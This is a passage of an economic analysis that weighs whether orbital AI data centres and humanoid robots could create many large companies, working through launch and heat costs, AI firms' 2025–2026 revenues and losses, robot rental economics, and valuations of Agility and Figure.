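Electricity for a kilowatt of computing on the ground costs about $610 a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Launch costs alone would equal that bill at a launch price of about $310 per kilogram for the lighter satellite and $150 for the heavier one. This leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so the actual break-even launch price would be lower.

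Electricity is also a small part of what AI computing costs. If chips that use one kilowatt cost $30,000 and last five years, they cost $6,000 a year, about ten times as much as their electricity. If they lasted only four years in orbit because nobody could repair them, they would cost $7,500 a year, and the extra $1,500 would be more than twice the electricity bill on the ground. The stronger argument for orbit is speed, since a company that would have to wait several years for power on Earth may pay a lot to start sooner.

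Heat is the most basic engineering obstacle. Space has no air or water to carry it away, so a satellite must radiate all of it. A flat radiator at 27°C emits about 0.8 kilowatts per square metre, counting both sides. A 100-kilowatt satellite would need at least 120 square metres of radiators, and about 300 square metres of solar panels to supply its power. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but the chips would have to tolerate the heat.

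Radiation is another problem, though perhaps a manageable one. When Google tested its chips in a proton beam, the memory was the most sensitive part, and it started to show irregularities only at almost three times the dose Google expected over five years. Large AI models also need thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, which is much easier over a cable than between moving satellites. SpaceX plans to move work to other satellites when one fails, which suits answering users' questions better than training a large model, because training needs many chips to work together for weeks.

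The amount of cargo may be the least realistic part of the plan. SpaceX eventually wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which it estimates would require launching about a million tonnes a year. That is roughly 450 times what it launched in 2025 and would take 10,000 flights of the current Starship, or 27 a day.

At low prices, the launch market would also need this much cargo to stay sizeable. At $200 per kilogram, launching everything SpaceX carried in 2025 would be worth only about $440 million. To match the $19.2 billion that Eurospace estimates for all launches that year, rocket companies would have to carry 96,000 tonnes. Launching a million tonnes a year would be worth $200 billion at that price, but most of the satellites would be SpaceX's own.

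Successful data centres in orbit would therefore probably add to SpaceX's lead before they created many new companies. Google might become a large operator, but it would still need to buy launches. Much of the revenue would also replace sales by data centres on the ground, because both would sell computing.

### How many space companies are large

SpaceX is the only company that clearly passes the test on space revenue alone. Three others might, depending on what counts as space. Lockheed Martin's space division had sales of about $12.5 billion in 2024, but that includes nuclear missiles for submarines. Northrop Grumman's space division has sales of roughly $11 billion a year, some of it from missile defence. China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the state-owned group that makes the Long March rockets, has revenue of more than $40 billion, but it also makes missiles, and it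 is unclear how much of that comes from space.

Counting all three along with SpaceX, Intuitive and Nvidia gives six large companies in physical AI and space. That is closer to ten, but the count includes defence contractors that have been large for decades and owe little of their size to AI.

Satellite television is unlikely to supply more large companies. It is still a $66 billion market, but sales fell by 8 per cent in 2025, and the American broadcaster Dish DBS filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2026. A better candidate is the European company that Airbus, Thales and Leonardo plan to create by combining their space businesses, which had revenue of about €6.5 billion ($7.5 billion) in 2024. The merged company would be near the threshold, but it would replace three competitors.

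Amazon Leo has a more direct route to $10 billion in annual revenue, because Starlink has already shown that there is demand for satellite internet. At Starlink's 2025 revenue per customer, Amazon would need eight or nine million customers. It can afford to lose money for years while it signs them up, but it has to get the satellites into orbit first.

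## Comparing with the large AI companies

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* estimates that the company was earning about $87 million a year at the start of 2024, so almost all of this business is less than three years old.

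### How large the leaders are

| Business | Revenue, third quarter 2025 | Revenue, second quarter 2026 | Revenue, third quarter 2026 | Operating result, third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | about $3.5 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | –$10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| SpaceX's AI business | $0.8 billion | $2.6 billion | $7.6 billion | – |

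The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and SpaceX's year-earlier figure comes from *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The first two rows aren't quite comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a cloud company sold $100 of AI and kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI might report $80. Part of SpaceX's increase came from buying Cursor, which makes coding software and already had customers.

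Annualised figures need more caution because they extrapolate a full year from a short period. OpenAI told investors it ended September at a rate of about $50 billion a year, but its revenue for the whole quarter works out at $40 billion a year. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the $50 billion was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month before.

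Even so, a new technology market can reach tens of billions of dollars within a few years, and rivals can grow quickly at the same time. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year Anthropic overtook it.

Investors have also been willing to fund years of losses. OpenAI spends more than $2 for every dollar it earns. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion in June. A robot maker with similar demand could probably raise enough to build its factories long before it made a profit.

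However, AI hasn't yet produced ten new large companies. All three businesses have had more than $10 billion in revenue this year, but OpenAI is far from covering its costs, and SpaceX was large without its AI business. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also earn a lot from AI, but they were already among the world's biggest companies when the boom began.

### How much the AI companies keep

A few sellers dominate at least part of the AI market. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the share of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at 54 per cent of AI coding by businesses. That share alone adds 2,916 points to the HHI for AI coding, enough to make that market highly concentrated. The HHI for all AI revenue is harder to calculate because Google sells its models as part of much larger businesses.

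Much of the revenue goes to suppliers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, down from about 200 per cent a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives figures of $2.4 billion to serve customers and $9.7 billion for research on future models, which together make up 74 per cent of revenue. The two sources probably define computing costs differently, but by either count suppliers received more than half of the revenue.

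OpenAI's position was worse in 2025. It had $34 billion in costs and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its revenue was $13.07 billion, so it paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

Suppliers' revenue also overlaps with the AI companies' own. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, which should happen in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, more than SpaceX's AI business earned from all its customers in the third quarter. When a Claude customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays SpaceX, both companies report revenue, just as a robot maker and its motor supplier do. SpaceX could also lose this income quickly, since either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

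Anthropic's other agreements are harder to leave. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion in total, of which $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon require at least $269 billion over the next decade, however little computing Anthropic uses. But about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back with little or no notice.

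Competition has already forced prices down. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, equal to 5 per cent of second-quarter sales. Dina reports that OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively. Open models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. PitchBook finds that those from Meta and DeepSeek have narrowed the gap in test results, and that a lead on such tests tends to halve within six to 12 months. But open models lack the support and links to a company's other software that keep large customers from switching.

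So far, new usage has outweighed the price cuts many times over. Whether that usage will eventually pay for the data centres is uncertain. EconoTimes cites the research firm Gartner, which estimates that their owners need $8.5 trillion by 2030 but will receive at most $3.6 trillion in AI-linked revenue.

### How many robots would match one quarter

Humanoid makers would have to sell about 570,000 robots a quarter, at roughly $30,000 each, to match Anthropic's $17 billion in quarterly revenue. They sold nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, or about 12,500 a quarter, so their sales would have to grow to about 46 times that rate. To match just the $5.4 billion that Anthropic added between the second and third quarters, they would have to sell another 180,000 robots in three months.

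The industry would have to build, deliver and install all 570,000 robots in one quarter. Tesla's production line in California, the largest so far, is designed to produce up to 250,000 robots a quarter, so the industry would need more than two such lines running at full capacity. Even at the $17,000 per robot that Bank of America forecasts for 2030, the parts would cost $9.7 billion. If each robot took one person two days to set up, installation would occupy more than 18,000 people for the quarter.

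AI companies also need factories and construction crews. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings for AI in the third quarter, about 11 times what the world is on course to spend on humanoids in all of 2026. But a data centre can serve new customers as soon as they sign up, and when one customer stops work for the night, another can use the same chips, whereas a robot in an Ohio warehouse can't do work in Lyon.

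Mistakes are also more expensive. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics* that a person can reread a bad summary from a language model, whereas a robot arm that misjudges a package can stop an entire conveyor. Repairs and interruptions can use up the labour savings. Andrei Danescu, who runs the warehouse-robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that demonstrations are easy to put together. He thinks buyers should look for a robot that has worked at a hundred sites for a year or two.

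Slow installation could help more companies survive, though. A better chatbot can take customers from its rivals within weeks, but a better robot can replace existing ones only as fast as its maker can build it and customers can install it. A hospital that has already bought a robot may also keep it until it wears out. The leaders in robotics may therefore grow more slowly than Anthropic did, which would give local rivals more time to respond.

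### What investors have put into physical AI

Venture investment shows what investors believe about future sales, but it is not evidence that customers are buying. Published investment totals vary almost as much as market forecasts do.

| Source of the total | What it covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, cited by Sapphire | Physical AI | $12.7 billion | $21.8 billion | – |
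| PitchBook, cited by O’Shei | Robotics and physical AI start-ups | less than half of 2025 | $27.6 billion | – |
| F-Prime, using PitchBook data | Robotics | $19.9 billion | $22.1 billion | $50.7 billion by September |
| AsiaAI.FYI | Physical AI, including vehicles and aerospace | – | – | $47.4 billion in the first half |
| Crunchbase | Robotics start-ups | – | $4.3 billion in the third quarter | $9.9 billion in the third quarter |
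| Dealroom | Humanoid start-ups | – | less than $6 billion | nearly $12 billion by November |

The first row comes from *Physical AI*, by the venture firm Sapphire Ventures. The F-Prime figures come from Faisal's *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (2026), the wider count from AsiaAI.FYI's *Physical AI's $47.4B Surge* (2026), and the Crunchbase data from Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*.

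Three of these totals use PitchBook's data but differ in both size and growth. Sapphire's and F-Prime's totals are $0.3 billion apart for 2025 but $7.2 billion apart for 2024, so investment rose by 72 per cent in 2025 by Sapphire's count and by 11 per cent by F-Prime's. F-Prime may have included some very large 2024 deals that Sapphire left out, perhaps in driverless cars. The Dealroom figure is smaller mainly because it covers only humanoids. It is also less than the $14 billion invested in Chinese embodied AI in the first half of 2026 alone, so that Chinese count must cover many other machines.

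All the investment counts that extend to 2026 show a large increase. F-Prime expects $60.7 billion for the full year, nearly three times its total for 2025. If F-Prime's definition covers everything Dealroom counts as humanoid investment, about a fifth of that is for humanoids. Investors have put roughly eight times as much into humanoid start-ups this year as customers are on course to spend on humanoids.

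A few companies receive most of the money. The 1,009 deals in PitchBook's wider 2025 count averaged about $27 million each. Atoms, Travis Kalanick's industrial automation company, raised $1.7 billion in one round, about 62 times that average and more than a year of worldwide humanoid sales. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026. If F-Prime's total includes that round, it accounts for nearly a third of the money invested by September. Ordinary start-ups, like the ones that have been closing in China, can therefore run short of funds even when total investment is at a record.

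Crunchbase also lists about 75 robotics unicorns, private companies that investors value at $1 billion or more, and 45 of them reached that level this year. Even this many unicorns may not produce ten large companies. A mature manufacturer might be worth twice its annual sales, so a $1 billion valuation could be reasonable for a company that never sells more than $500 million a year.

### What Agility's valuation requires

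Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, plans to go public at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. It rents out its robots, and *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) gives the rental price as roughly $8,500 a month and the running cost as $10 to $12 an hour. Beer discounts these numbers because they come from a company that is selling shares.

To work back from the valuation, suppose investors want a return of 20 per cent a year for five years, and the company is then worth 20 times its annual profit:

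profit needed in 2031 = $2.5 billion × 1.2^5 ÷ 20 = about $311 million

Suppose also that each robot runs for two shifts a day, or 4,000 hours a year, that its running cost of $11 an hour includes wear, and that Agility spends $500 million a year on research, sales and tax. Agility would then have to earn $811 million a year from its robots before deducting that $500 million.

| Case | Rent per robot per year | Running cost per year | Robots on rent | Revenue | Profit margin |
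|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agility's figures | $102,000 | $44,000 | 14,000 | $1.4 billion | 22% |
| Robot works at half a person's speed | $60,000 | $44,000 | 51,000 | $3.0 billion | 10% |
| Half speed, and running cost falls to $3 an hour | $60,000 | $12,000 | 17,000 | $1.0 billion | 31% |

In the first case, the customer pays $25.50 for each hour the robot runs, less than the $30 an hour that Agility says a worker costs. But JPMorgan estimates that today's humanoids work at half a person's speed, and at that speed a customer who paid more than $60,000 a year would lose money. At that rent, Agility would need more than three times as many robots to justify the same valuation. The third case uses the upper end of the running cost that Agility hopes to reach as production grows. Even in that case, rivals with similar costs could push the rent below $60,000.

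All makers together shipped about 4,000 humanoids to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. Agility would have to deploy at least three times that many. Yet its revenue would be no more than $3 billion in any of these cases, so its investors could earn the returns they hope for without Agility becoming a large company.

Figure's valuation, which Sapphire puts at $39 billion, is much harder to justify. With the same return and multiple of profit, Figure would need to make about $4.9 billion a year in profit by 2031. At a 22 per cent margin, that requires $22 billion in revenue, as much as IDC's forecast implies for all humanoid makers combined in 2030. At a 10 per cent margin, it requires about $49 billion. Figure could collect more per robot by renting its robots out, and investors who accept a lower return need less growth. Even then, the valuation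 is justified only if the market grows much faster than IDC expects or Figure takes most of it.

In October 2025 SoftBank agreed to buy ABB's robotics division, one of the four big makers of industrial arms, for $5.4 billion, or about 2.3 times its 2024 revenue of $2.3 billion. Anthropic's share sale valued the company at a much higher multiple, about 22 times its annualised revenue, and investors valued Physical Intelligence at $11.7 billion before it had any revenue. Investors in both companies are paying for growth, but Anthropic has already grown a lot.

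### How large technology companies are entering

Jeff Cardenas, head of the humanoid maker Apptronik, argues in Sapphire's *Physical AI* that big technology companies have to enter this market. He would benefit if they did, and Google has already invested in his company, but the big companies' recent actions mostly support his claim.

Some of the large AI companies are building the technology themselves. Google released its first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, and Meta set up a humanoid team the same year. Tesla is the furthest along in manufacturing. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, but it doesn't sell them, so they add nothing to its revenue from physical AI. A technology company could therefore automate a great deal of work without becoming one of the ten large companies, and independent robot makers would lose a potential customer.

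Others, including SoftBank and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, buy robot companies outright. In January 2026, Mobileye agreed to pay about $900 million for Mentee Robotics, a humanoid start-up. Mobileye's chief executive had co-founded Mentee, so the price is weaker evidence of Mentee's value than a bid from an unrelated buyer would be.

Amazon bought Kiva Systems, the leading maker of warehouse robots, for $775 million in 2012 and then stopped selling Kiva's machines to other businesses. Quiet Logistics, a Kiva customer, responded by developing its own robots and founding Locus Robotics. The purchase removed one independent company but left an opening for others. New firms can best use such an opening when they can develop a competitive robot cheaply, and the rising cost of training robot models could make that harder today.

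The most common approach is to buy a minority stake. Nvidia has done this with several robot companies, SoftBank led Skild AI's $1.4 billion round, and Alphabet's growth fund led a $600 million round for Physical Intelligence in November 2025. For now, these investments leave the start-ups independent.

Anthropic is an encouraging precedent, because it became large while two much bigger companies owned part of it. Zinner reports that its agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent. Amazon has also offered up to $15 billion in further financing and Google up to $20 billion. Amazon's offer depends partly on Anthropic's progress in taking delivery of computing capacity. Both companies can therefore recover some of their investment as sales. A robot maker that takes money from a chip or cloud company might accept similar terms. It would stay independent by the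 test used here, but switching suppliers could become harder.

The richest AI companies could easily afford to buy robotics companies. Anthropic's share sale raised more than F-Prime expects all robotics companies to raise in 2026, and Anthropic could buy Figure for $39 billion with shares worth about 2.6 per cent of its own value. But Anthropic needs much of its cash for computing, and competition authorities might block the largest deals. Owning a robot maker could also put off other customers. If general AI models become good at controlling robots, a company that sells them to every robot maker may earn more than one that competes with those makers.
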